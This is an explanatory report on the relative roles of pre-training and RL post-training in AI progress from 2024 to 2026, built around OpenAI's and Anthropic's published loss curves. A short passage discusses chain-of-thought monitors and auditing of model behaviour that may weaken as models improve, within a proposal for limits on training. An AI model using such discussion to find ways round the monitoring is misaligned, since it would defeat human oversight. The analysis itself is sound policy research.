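A company's compute also goes to experiments, failed runs and models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were 12.3% and 22.6% over slightly later periods. A company could therefore put most of its compute into post-training and still use more for pre-training than for post-training in the final run of each model it releases.

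Olmo 3's post-training used compute beyond the final run. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, because there is less theory to guide the choice than in pre-training. Testing the results also took a larger share of the compute, since reasoning models write long answers. Even so, pre-training took most of the total GPU-hours.

Some of the compute that companies use for RL doesn't adjust the model's parameters. Lambert cites the models that grade answers no program can check, and the monitoring of models' reasoning. OpenAI says this monitoring adds about 20% to the compute for the output it monitors. Models' attempts at tasks have also become long. In one day of training at Microsoft AI, the median attempt lasted 7 minutes in maths and science, and 93 minutes in software engineering, with 249 rounds of tool use.

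The compute used for pre-training can grow even as its share of the total falls. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025. If the two companies' combined compute grew only that much between early 2024 and late 2026, 7% of the later total would still be 1.8 times as much as 67% of the earlier one.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

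GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, including coding and search, although OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to how cheap post-training still was. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, tripling the pre-training would have cost another $400 million, and tripling the post-training another $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that, with the new methods for training reasoning models, tripling the post-training was at least as useful as tripling the pre-training.

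OpenAI could have applied these methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company had too little time. Large models take longer to run through RL problems, good problems take time to collect, and developers need to experiment before they can scale up a new method. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently ahead in coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could.

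The lower figure covers only the final training run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025.

Scaling up post-training improved models for little extra compute, partly because it started so small. Once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, tripling it doubles total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected post-training's rapid growth to last little more than a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

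Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, give post-training even more credit, attributing OpenAI's gains over about 18 months to post-training on a single base model. If they are right, pre-training contributed almost nothing to OpenAI's progress in that period, even though the finished models depended on it. The loss figures OpenAI has since published for GPT-4.5 and later models are a more direct test of what changed in its base models.

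### How much information a reward contains

RL gets very little information for the compute it uses. Suppose a model writes a 10,000-token solution and a checker marks it right or wrong. If the model's chance of success is p, the average information in the mark is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%, so a model that nearly always fails learns little from another failure.

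In pre-training, a 10,000-token document has a correct next token at every position. If the model's loss is 1.4 nats per token, each token provides about 2 bits (1.4 ÷ ln 2), so the document provides about 20,000 bits. The mark in RL provides at most 1 bit, so the document provides at least 20,000 times as much information. By Zhang and colleagues' count, RL also takes about 5/3 as many calculations per token as pre-training, so for the same compute, pre-training provides more than 33,000 times as much information.

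Longer attempts make the ratio worse because one reward has to cover more steps. In a statement quoted by Digital Applied (2026), Cursor describes attempts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, which make it increasingly hard to work out which steps deserve the credit.

But the number of bits doesn't measure how useful they are for learning to solve problems. Many of the 20,000 bits concern wording, names and other details that don't help solve a problem, and some reflect choices that no model could predict. The single bit from the checker records whether the solution works. Because it applies to the model's own attempt, it can correct mistakes the model actually makes, which may not appear in a document written by someone else.

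Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed only 4,358 bits of information to make Olmo 3 fairly good at grade-school maths. A million attempts with one-bit rewards could provide up to a million bits, about 230 times as much. But that is only 125 kilobytes, less than the text of a short novel, so RL with such rewards is a poor way to teach a model many new facts. It is much better suited to changing how a model uses what it already knows.

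### What the same gain would cost in pre-training

Compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement from post-training as the extra pre-training that would have achieved the same result:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is C′/C, where C is the pre-training compute of the model with the improvement and C′ is the pre-training compute that a model without it would need to reach the same score. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o would have needed nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 in graduate-level science, which is a compute-equivalent gain of 9.

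Epoch AI treats reasoning training in general as roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training that includes reasoning training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training. Post-training is only 9% of the first model's training cost, but matching its performance with the older methods would cost another $180 million.

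This doesn't mean that 90% of the model's capability comes from post-training, because the same $2 million would achieve nothing without a base model. Epoch AI also warns that the gain varies between tests. It would be close to 1 on questions about obscure facts, which post-training hardly helps with, and it has no finite value if no amount of pre-training alone would reach the post-trained model's score.

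In June 2026, Hugh Zhang applied modern post-training, using SFT and RL, to a version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. The model reached 24% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, near the score of a fine-tuned GPT-3 pre-trained with over 100 times as much compute. Taken at face value, this result means that better post-training had almost the same effect as a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute.

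However, the worked solutions for SFT came from a newer, stronger model. GPT-2 therefore learned from the results of that model's pre-training and post-training, and the compute for those stages isn't counted in GPT-2's own. Zhang's result is good evidence that a weak base model can learn to do far more than its developers got it to do, but it is weaker evidence that post-training can replace pre-training, since someone had to pre-train the stronger model first.

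The same design, with new post-training on an old base model, could help settle how much each stage contributed between 2024 and 2026. To avoid the problem with Zhang's experiment, the training data would have to exclude solutions from models newer than the base model. That would be hard because current post-training relies so heavily on other models' outputs.

### The RL scaling curve

Khatri and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts how much a model will gain from more RL. They settled on an S-shaped curve:

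R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that are correct after RL with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, which R(C) approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 10,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1.

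| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% |

The step from 10,000 to 100,000 hours adds 16 points, and the next tenfold increase adds only 3.

To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They measured its progress on 1,000 similar problems kept out of training, giving it 16 attempts at each. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest.

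The ceiling depended on the RL method. Calculating the final layer's outputs with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Raising the maximum length of an attempt from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. Many other changes mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling.

The base model mattered too. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, had a far higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and surpassed its results with a sixth of the RL compute. Among Shen and colleagues' smallest chess models, those with lower pre-training loss also had higher estimated ceilings.

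Such a ceiling therefore applies to one model, trained with one method on one set of problems. A developer near it would gain little by running the same RL for longer, but could still raise the ceiling by improving the RL method or starting from a better base model. So even clear evidence of a ceiling wouldn't rule out further gains from post-training.

It is also hard to tell how close a model is to its ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with the kind of straight line that Shen and colleagues used for chess. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, because the curve usually flattens later in training than most RL runs reach. Predictions up to twice the compute were very reliable in maths, but less so in coding and planning. Developers have been increasing RL compute by much more than that, tenfold at a time.

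RL may run short of compute before it reaches any ceiling. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic increased post-training's share of their compute 11-fold in under three years, to more than half, with much of the increase coming at the expense of pre-training. That share can no longer even double, so further tenfold increases in RL will have to come almost entirely from growth in total compute or greater efficiency.

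## What do OpenAI's and Anthropic's own pre-training figures show?

OpenAI's base models hardly improved at predicting text between GPT-4, in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Its finished models became far more capable in that time, so most of the progress must have come from something other than lower pre-training loss, mainly reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning. In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly, but the main capability indexes showed no matching acceleration. Anthropic has published its own curve, and its chief scientist also credits RL with large gains that the loss doesn't reflect.

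### Thirteen models tested on OpenAI's own code

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of 13 of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The series runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model. OpenAI measured each base model's loss on the same sample of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

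overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The table converts them into other units.

| Model or level | Loss | Average probability of the correct token | Perplexity | One million tokens of this code, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | 2.7 | 179 kilobytes |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | 2.5 | 164 kilobytes |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% | 2.1 | 137 kilobytes |
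| Level where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50–51% | 2.0 | 126 to 123 kilobytes |

The third column shows the geometric mean, so a model that gave every correct token exactly this probability would have the same loss. The last column follows from a theorem of Claude Shannon's, which implies that a program can store a token in about −log₂ p bits if a model gave it a probability of p, so better predictions let the program store text in fewer bits.

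Pachocki bases his thesis on this equivalence. In his view, a model's intelligence comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data, and AI's many other methods are mostly "harnessing" it. He considers progress in compression the key to understanding progress in AI.

The rise from 40% to 47% understates the improvement on harder tokens, because the average includes many that any model predicts easily, such as closing brackets. If 70% of the tokens are easy, with a loss of 0.05 each, a model with an overall loss of 0.91 gives the correct token an average probability of 5.4% at the remaining positions, and a model with an overall loss of 0.76 gives it 8.9%. The gains also multiply over a passage, so the better model would typically give 100 tokens of the test code a probability about three million times as high. A modest fall in loss could therefore turn a program that a base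 model almost never writes into one that it writes often enough for RL to reinforce.

That doesn't establish that lower loss caused the mathematical results. OpenAI was also increasing its RL, so the model with a loss of 0.76 probably had better post-training than its predecessors.

The base model's loss is measured before RL, so RL doesn't affect it. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity either. If OpenAI's finished models improve while the loss stays the same, the most likely causes are post-training and test-time compute.

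### Large gains at the same loss

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the models' loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for the much larger GPT-4.5. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was "almost entirely in post-training and in the shift to reasoning models".

GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example of capability rising with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives them roughly the same loss but scores of 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A table from Epoch AI puts o3 slightly lower, at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The scores can shift when Epoch AI refits the index to new results. The two figures for o3 imply a gain of 20 to 22 points in the eleven months between the releases. OpenAI's reasoning models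 from that period included o1-mini, which scored 136.6, and o1, which scored 142.7.

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the best score among non-reasoning models has risen by 6 points a year. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate.

Other measures also began to rise faster while OpenAI's loss was flat. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024. It also finds a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the time horizon, which the research organisation METR defines as the length of task at which models fail half the time. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

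GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than the models around it, about the same as GPT-5.5's in 2026. GPT-5 had a weaker base model, with a loss close to GPT-4's, but its post-training was newer and it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks. The otherwise flat losses from GPT-4 to GPT-5 also fit Kourabi and Patel's account, in which OpenAI made about 18 months of progress on a single base model.

The earlier stages may have improved even if the loss stayed flat. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which could reveal such an improvement. If OpenAI reached GPT-4's loss with a smaller model, its pre-training had become more efficient. A smaller model also needs less compute to generate each attempt, so the same compute budget allows more RL.

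A bigger gap in the argument is that it doesn't account for mid-training. Training on mathematical data may barely improve a model's predictions of ordinary company code, but it can determine how well the model responds to RL, as it did in *OctoThinker*'s experiments. OpenAI already had a mid-training team when it built GPT-4o. Some of the 20 points between GPT-4o and o3 could come from changes to mid-training that would barely affect the results of a test on code. So the comparison rules out a large contribution from better general prediction, but it doesn't show that post-training produced the whole gain.

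### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but wrote that large-scale RL had greatly increased capability, as measured by the ECI among other things, while hardly changing the loss. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report, summarises this part of the argument.

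That is partly true by definition, because the loss is measured before RL. Kaplan adds that the gains from RL were large. Unlike outsiders, he has seen Anthropic's results at both stages, so his statement is good evidence that RL mattered a great deal at a second company.

METR notes that OpenAI's loss was relatively flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. If lower loss were the main source of progress in those years, Anthropic's models should have pulled ahead, but instead OpenAI's progress sped up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) breaks the ECI trend down by company and finds that only OpenAI's scores accelerated in 2024. They began to rise roughly twice as fast, and OpenAI took the lead for a while. Anthropic's scores kept their earlier pace until late 2025, when their rate of increase also about doubled.

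nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same boost from large-scale RL, and that it simply reached Anthropic later. This fits Kaplan's statement. It would also explain why the frontier didn't speed up twice, since each company accelerated once.

Pre-training may still have contributed steadily to the scores. Before either company's scores accelerated, Anthropic's were rising slightly faster than OpenAI's, as we would expect if its base models were improving more. Anthropic's later acceleration is also harder to attribute to RL alone, because its loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026. As nostalgebraist acknowledges, the data for each company are sparse and noisy, so the exact dates of these changes are uncertain.

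### A much faster fall in 2026

OpenAI's loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published figures for METR, leaving out the internal model.

| Period | Fall in loss per year |
|---|---|
| 2022 to February 2026 | 0.022 |
| From February 2026 | 0.156 |

The second rate is 7.1 times the first. At that rate, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November 2026, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

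The factor of seven is uncertain, though the change of direction itself is much clearer. Techkoll reports that METR gets anything from four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend. The ratio is sensitive because it divides by the earlier rate, which is very small since the loss barely moved for most of that period. Much of the fall before 2026 came in a single step, the 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a fit that started with GPT-4 could give quite a different ratio.

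gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI may simply have resumed scaling up its pre-training after a two-year gap, so METR's chart may not show that something new happened in February 2026.

### Why capability indexes didn't speed up

If lower loss makes models more capable, the indexes should have started rising faster too. METR found no such change in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the MCI. The next table compares the two measures. Its last two rows use METR's fitted lines for OpenAI's loss and Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year for the best model from any company.

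| Comparison | Length | Change in loss | Change in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 | 11 months | almost none | +20 to +22 |
| September 2024 to February 2026 | 17 months | −0.03 | about +20 |
| February to November 2026 | 9 months | −0.12 | about +10 if the trend held |

Each 0.01 drop in loss came with a gain of more than six ECI points in the earlier period but less than one in the later period, so no fixed ratio between loss and capability fits both.

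On 5 December, three METR researchers offered a tentative explanation, which Techkoll summarises. They think models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as well as in loss. One model might use 10,000 tokens to test several approaches and catch its mistakes, while another with the same loss gains little from them. Benchmark scores can therefore rise even when the loss doesn't improve. The ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so both kinds of progress raise scores on them.

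As a hypothetical example, suppose that in 2025 better use of output tokens added 12 ECI points and lower loss added 2. In 2026, better use of output tokens added 4 and lower loss added 10. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, even though most of the gain came from output tokens in 2025 and from lower loss in 2026.

The explanation is plausible because it fits what happened with o1 and o3. But it works only if one source of progress slowed at about the time the other sped up, and by a similar amount. METR calls it a possibility and published it as a research note, a format that gets less review than its reports.

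Another possible explanation is that the index did speed up, but too little to detect. If lower loss added one ECI point per year until February, a rate seven times as fast would add seven, raising the total from 14 points per year to 20. Over nine months, the difference would be 4.5 points. An acceleration of this size could easily look like noise, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3 alone is more than three points wide and the frontier moves only when a company releases a new best model.

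Epoch AI's account of GPT-4.5 suggests that post-training may also need time to catch up with a better base model. If so, some of the benefit of 2026's lower losses has yet to appear in any benchmark. The tests may have become too easy for the best models, as Kinniment and colleagues hint by calling capabilities "harder to measure" in the full title of their report. An index built on those tests would then understate recent progress.

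### Doubts about the test

The remaining explanation is that the loss on this particular code fell faster than the loss on text in general. Toby Ord has raised this objection and, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of the measurement. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) links to the specific criticism that recent models train with more focus on code, so they would get better at predicting code even if they got no better at anything else.

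Ivanov tested how much the choice of text matters, using 19 open reasoning models. He calculated their base models' losses on three collections of text newer than the models' training data: web text, code and a mixture of other material. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the choice between them made little difference to his main result, which suggests that code is a reasonable kind of text to measure loss on.

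Ivanov's work gives less reason to trust OpenAI's chart. Each of Ivanov's collections combined three datasets, and the correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker. OpenAI used one dataset, from one company's codebase, and acknowledges that the amount of text is small. Newer models may have learned from other code by the same programmers, or from the same internal conventions. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the test code, its style might also be unusually predictable to their successors.

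Ord's objection could explain part of the steep fall in 2026, and would also explain why the ECI shows no matching change, but it can't explain the flat loss between 2023 and 2025. If OpenAI was already adding code to its training data in those years, the loss on code should have fallen, so a flat line would suggest even less improvement on other text.

A change of tokenizer could have the opposite effect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split text with a tokenizer called cl100k, and GPT-4o uses a newer one called o200k. Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the chart may not correct for the switch. The loss is an average per token, so switching tokenizers can change the loss even if the model predicts the text equally well.

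Without a correction for the change in tokenizer, the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could hide a real improvement. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 950. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token adds up to 910 for the file. If GPT-4o has the same loss per token, its total is 864.5, or 0.86 per token on the old scale. That improvement would be more than half as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but the chart wouldn't show it. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is safer because both came after the switch.

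Loss per token is harder to compare between companies because their tokenizers differ. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If an Anthropic tokenizer split the same file into 1,300 tokens, a model that predicted it exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.70 and would appear to have reached the level where Pachocki expects transformative abilities.

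Several people at OpenAI replied that the correction is easy. They are right about tokenizers, since dividing the total loss by the number of bytes, as Olmo 3's developers do, corrects for the differences between them. It doesn't correct for differences in the test text. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own text, so METR warns against comparing the two series directly. The figures show how each company's loss changed over time, but not whose base models are better.

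### What a limit on loss would miss

Pachocki published the figures to support his proposal that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects these and other current auditing methods to work less well as the loss falls.

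Such a limit could apply soon. At the rate METR measured for 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

Loss has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power, which is that it reflects improvements in training methods. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A developer that found a better training method could build a much stronger model while staying under a compute limit.

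A limit on loss wouldn't restrict post-training. If developers had agreed in 2024 not to go far below GPT-4o's loss, the rule would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3 and GPT-5. Ivanov estimates from open models that such a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, though he doubts whether the estimate applies to closed ones.

Kaplan argues that a cap would also push developers to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica reports that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman similarly argues that algorithmic progress would keep accumulating under a cap, and that developers could use it all at once when the cap ended. He prefers limits on compute, or a delay before companies may use new models.

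Companies could also game the measure. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, but could be arbitrarily capable otherwise. Stein-Perlman also thinks loss would be easy to manipulate. But Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game, unless a company sabotaged its model's predictions on the test text. An outside body could make such sabotage harder by choosing the text and keeping it secret.

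However, developers wouldn't need to sabotage anything if they could choose when to measure loss. Researchers don't agree on where pre-training ends, and next-token training on code also works in mid-training and SFT. A company close to the limit could record its base model's loss, then train the model on another trillion tokens of code and call that post-training. A rule to prevent this would have to cover every later stage of next-token training, and it still wouldn't cover RL.

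## Why has pre-training improved again, and did post-trained models help?

OpenAI's base models probably improved quickly in 2026 mainly because the company resumed large pre-training runs after about two years and applied the research it had built up in the meantime. Better data probably contributed too. Post-trained models write some of the text that newer models are trained on, and they increasingly do research, but it is unknown how much of the improvement this explains.

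### OpenAI's gap in pre-training

According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o. The Information reported that OpenAI had recently struggled with pre-training, and that better pre-training had made Google's Gemini 3 so good. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that OpenAI had fixed these problems. They added that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had gained a lot from scaling up pre-training, so the method hadn't stopped working.

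OpenAI did pre-train one much larger model in this period, GPT-4.5. It did not match that model's loss again until GPT-5.5 in 2026, so part of that year's steep fall in loss brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached.

Epoch AI thinks post-training brought better returns, so the gap may have been a choice rather than a failure. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University describes a trade-off between pre-training, post-training and serving users. Companies didn't have enough compute for all three, or enough of it in one place for a much larger run.

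*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* points to the memory of the servers that run finished models. A model runs cheaply only if its parameters fit in the memory of a group of closely connected chips. Nvidia's older eight-chip servers have 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes, and its newer 72-chip systems have 14 to 20. A model with two trillion parameters at one byte each needs 2 terabytes, so it fits in the newer systems but not in the older ones. Google's comparable systems have 8 terabytes and Amazon's have 6. This is consistent with *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), which reports that the two best models of November 2025, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, relied mostly on Google's and Amazon's chips.

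But Nesov didn't expect OpenAI to have enough of the newer systems until mid to late 2026, and its models' loss began to fall early that year. Hardware is therefore a better explanation for the later models than for the start of the improvement.

### Spud and two years of research

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was preparing a new base model code-named Spud. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the model had "maybe two years worth of research that is coming to fruition". He also said he had spent most of the previous 18 months on the computing infrastructure for large training runs. His account therefore includes both better methods and larger scale.

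A backlog like this can make the loss fall suddenly even if research progresses steadily. Suppose pre-training methods become three times as efficient every year. A company that waits two years before its next run gets a ninefold gain all at once. If that run also uses ten times as much compute, it is equivalent to using 90 times as much compute with the old methods. The company's loss would stay flat for two years and then drop steeply.

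gw considers this the default explanation, which any other has to beat. By gw's estimate, five to six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up again, perhaps in several overlapping runs.

The evidence is circumstantial. Brockman was promoting a model that OpenAI hadn't released, and the loss figures came without the compute used for each model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits years of research and big bets on pre-training, reinforcement learning (RL) and alignment together. If the explanation is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog. The fast fall that METR measured had lasted only nine months by November, too short a time to tell.

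Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, measured by loss on private code and other text kept out of training. The gain came from tens of small changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, although Magic had expected a few big ideas to provide most of it. The company also found that many changes that help tiny models don't help large ones.

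### Better data or better model designs

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate how much earlier progress came from better model recipes (architecture and training settings) and how much came from better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public dataset, then trained small models using combinations of the two. One model might use the 2019 recipe with the 2025 data, and another the 2025 recipe with the 2019 data.

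They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Loss would have been a poor measure because a model predicts a text better if its training data resemble that text. They then used the scores to work out how much compute each improvement saved.

At the largest budget, 10¹⁹ calculations, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Efficiency gains multiply, so together these would cut it by a factor of about 44. On a logarithmic scale, which is fairer for comparing gains that multiply, better data account for about two-thirds of the progress.

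The shares credited to the recipe and the data hardly depend on which is counted first, unlike in the invented example of mid-training and RL. Patel and Han found that the sum of a recipe effect and a separate data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. New data helped old recipes about as much as it helped new ones.

But the experiment was very small. A budget of 10¹⁹ calculations is enough to train a model with 400 million parameters on about 4 billion tokens, and Magic's largest run used roughly 100,000 times as much compute. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less in large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering can even hurt large models, because it leaves so little text that they have to train on it dozens of times.

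Patel and Han also think their method undervalues model research. Much of that research made larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and a comparison at a small fixed budget can't measure this. Their data end in 2025, and they didn't test text written by models. The result makes better data a plausible cause of the improvement in 2026, but doesn't show how much it contributed.

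### AI help with the research

Post-trained models can also improve pre-training by doing research on it. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many dataset improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results.

The best evidence on AI help concerns Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which requires progress to double and AI to be a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*,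 thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If large-scale RL arrived late at Anthropic, as nostalgebraist suggests, that could also explain the acceleration.

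METR's estimate also covers overall capability, not base models in particular. AI help is a weak explanation for the start of OpenAI's improvement, because AI agents were far less useful during much of the two years of research behind Spud. AI help could have mattered more for later models.

### Training data written by models

Developers now use a lot of text written by post-trained models in the early stages of training, including worked answers and recorded agent runs. The agent runs in *Let It Flow* alone came to about 300 billion tokens, three times the size of Olmo 3's whole mid-training mix.

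Not every developer pre-trains on model-written text. Microsoft AI (2026) kept it out of pre-training for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, and removed AI-generated text from the data it collected. One of its principles was that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". The finished model is competitive with others of similar size in science, mathematics and coding. So a developer can build a strong model without model-written text, although the example doesn't show whether including it would have made the model better or cheaper to train.

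### One turn of the cycle

Text written by post-trained models can make a gain from RL look like a gain from pre-training or mid-training. Here is how that could happen, with invented numbers:

1. A base model solves hard maths problems in 2% of its attempts. RL raises this to 40%.
2. The trained model makes eight attempts at each of a million similar problems. A checker keeps the 3.2 million correct solutions. At 10,000 tokens each, they come to 32 billion tokens.
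3. The developer adds these solutions to the mid-training data of its next model, then applies the same RL as before.

| Model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 2% | 40% |
| Next model, with the first model's solutions | 30% | 55% |
| Next model, without those solutions | 5% | 43% |

The base model improved by 28 points, from 2% to 30%, and 25 of those points depended on solutions that the first model learned to write through RL. Someone who compared only base models would credit all 28 to the earlier stages. The gain from RL also fell from 38 points to 25, which would make RL appear to have become less important, but the gain would have stayed at 38 without the added solutions.

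The cycle also reduces the compute needed to reuse the results of RL, because the next model can learn from every token of a correct solution instead of from a single score for the whole solution.

Kaplan notes that RL doesn't affect the pre-training loss of the model it trains. But it can lower a later model's loss if the later model's training data includes the first model's solutions. The effect would be largest on text that resembles those solutions.

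Magic's measurements contain a possible example. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same loss on private code, and Nemotron did slightly worse on mathematical papers. But Nemotron's loss was 9% lower on step-by-step maths solutions written by another model, Kimi K3. This may be because NVIDIA used more model-written solutions in early training, though the two models differ in many other ways.

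### New abilities or repackaged knowledge

A model that rewrites a web page as a textbook chapter or a set of questions draws on what people wrote. Training on the rewritten pages may therefore help only because they present human knowledge in a more useful form, with no contribution from RL. This effect can be large. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies, rewording the text raised accuracy about tenfold without adding any facts.

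This argument is convincing for rewritten text, but less so for solutions that a checker has confirmed. For example, the solutions that Sun and colleagues' model learned to write in an invented language would be text that neither people nor the original model had produced. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Those solutions can't be copies of earlier human ones, though they may combine known methods.

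Researchers could separate the two effects by training copies of one base model on equal amounts of different data about the same problems.

| Added training data | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|
| Human-written solutions, repeated as needed | (starting point) |
| The base model's rewrites of those solutions | new wording |
| The base model's own solutions that passed a checker | the model's own attempts and the checker's marks |
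| Solutions by an RL-trained version that passed the same checker | RL |

The RL-trained version would have to come from the same base model, because if a larger model wrote the solutions, its better pre-training could explain the difference. All the copies would then go through the same RL, and the researchers would test them on new problems before and after.

If the rewrites did as well as the RL-trained version's solutions, repackaging would explain the gain. If the base model's own checked solutions did as well, the gain would come from the checker, because generating many attempts and filtering them could replace RL. If the RL-trained version's solutions did clearly better than both, that would show that RL had produced something the next model could learn from. The researchers should also report results separately for problems the base model never solved, since RL has the most to add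 there.

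## How fast do models improve when pre-training loss is held fixed?

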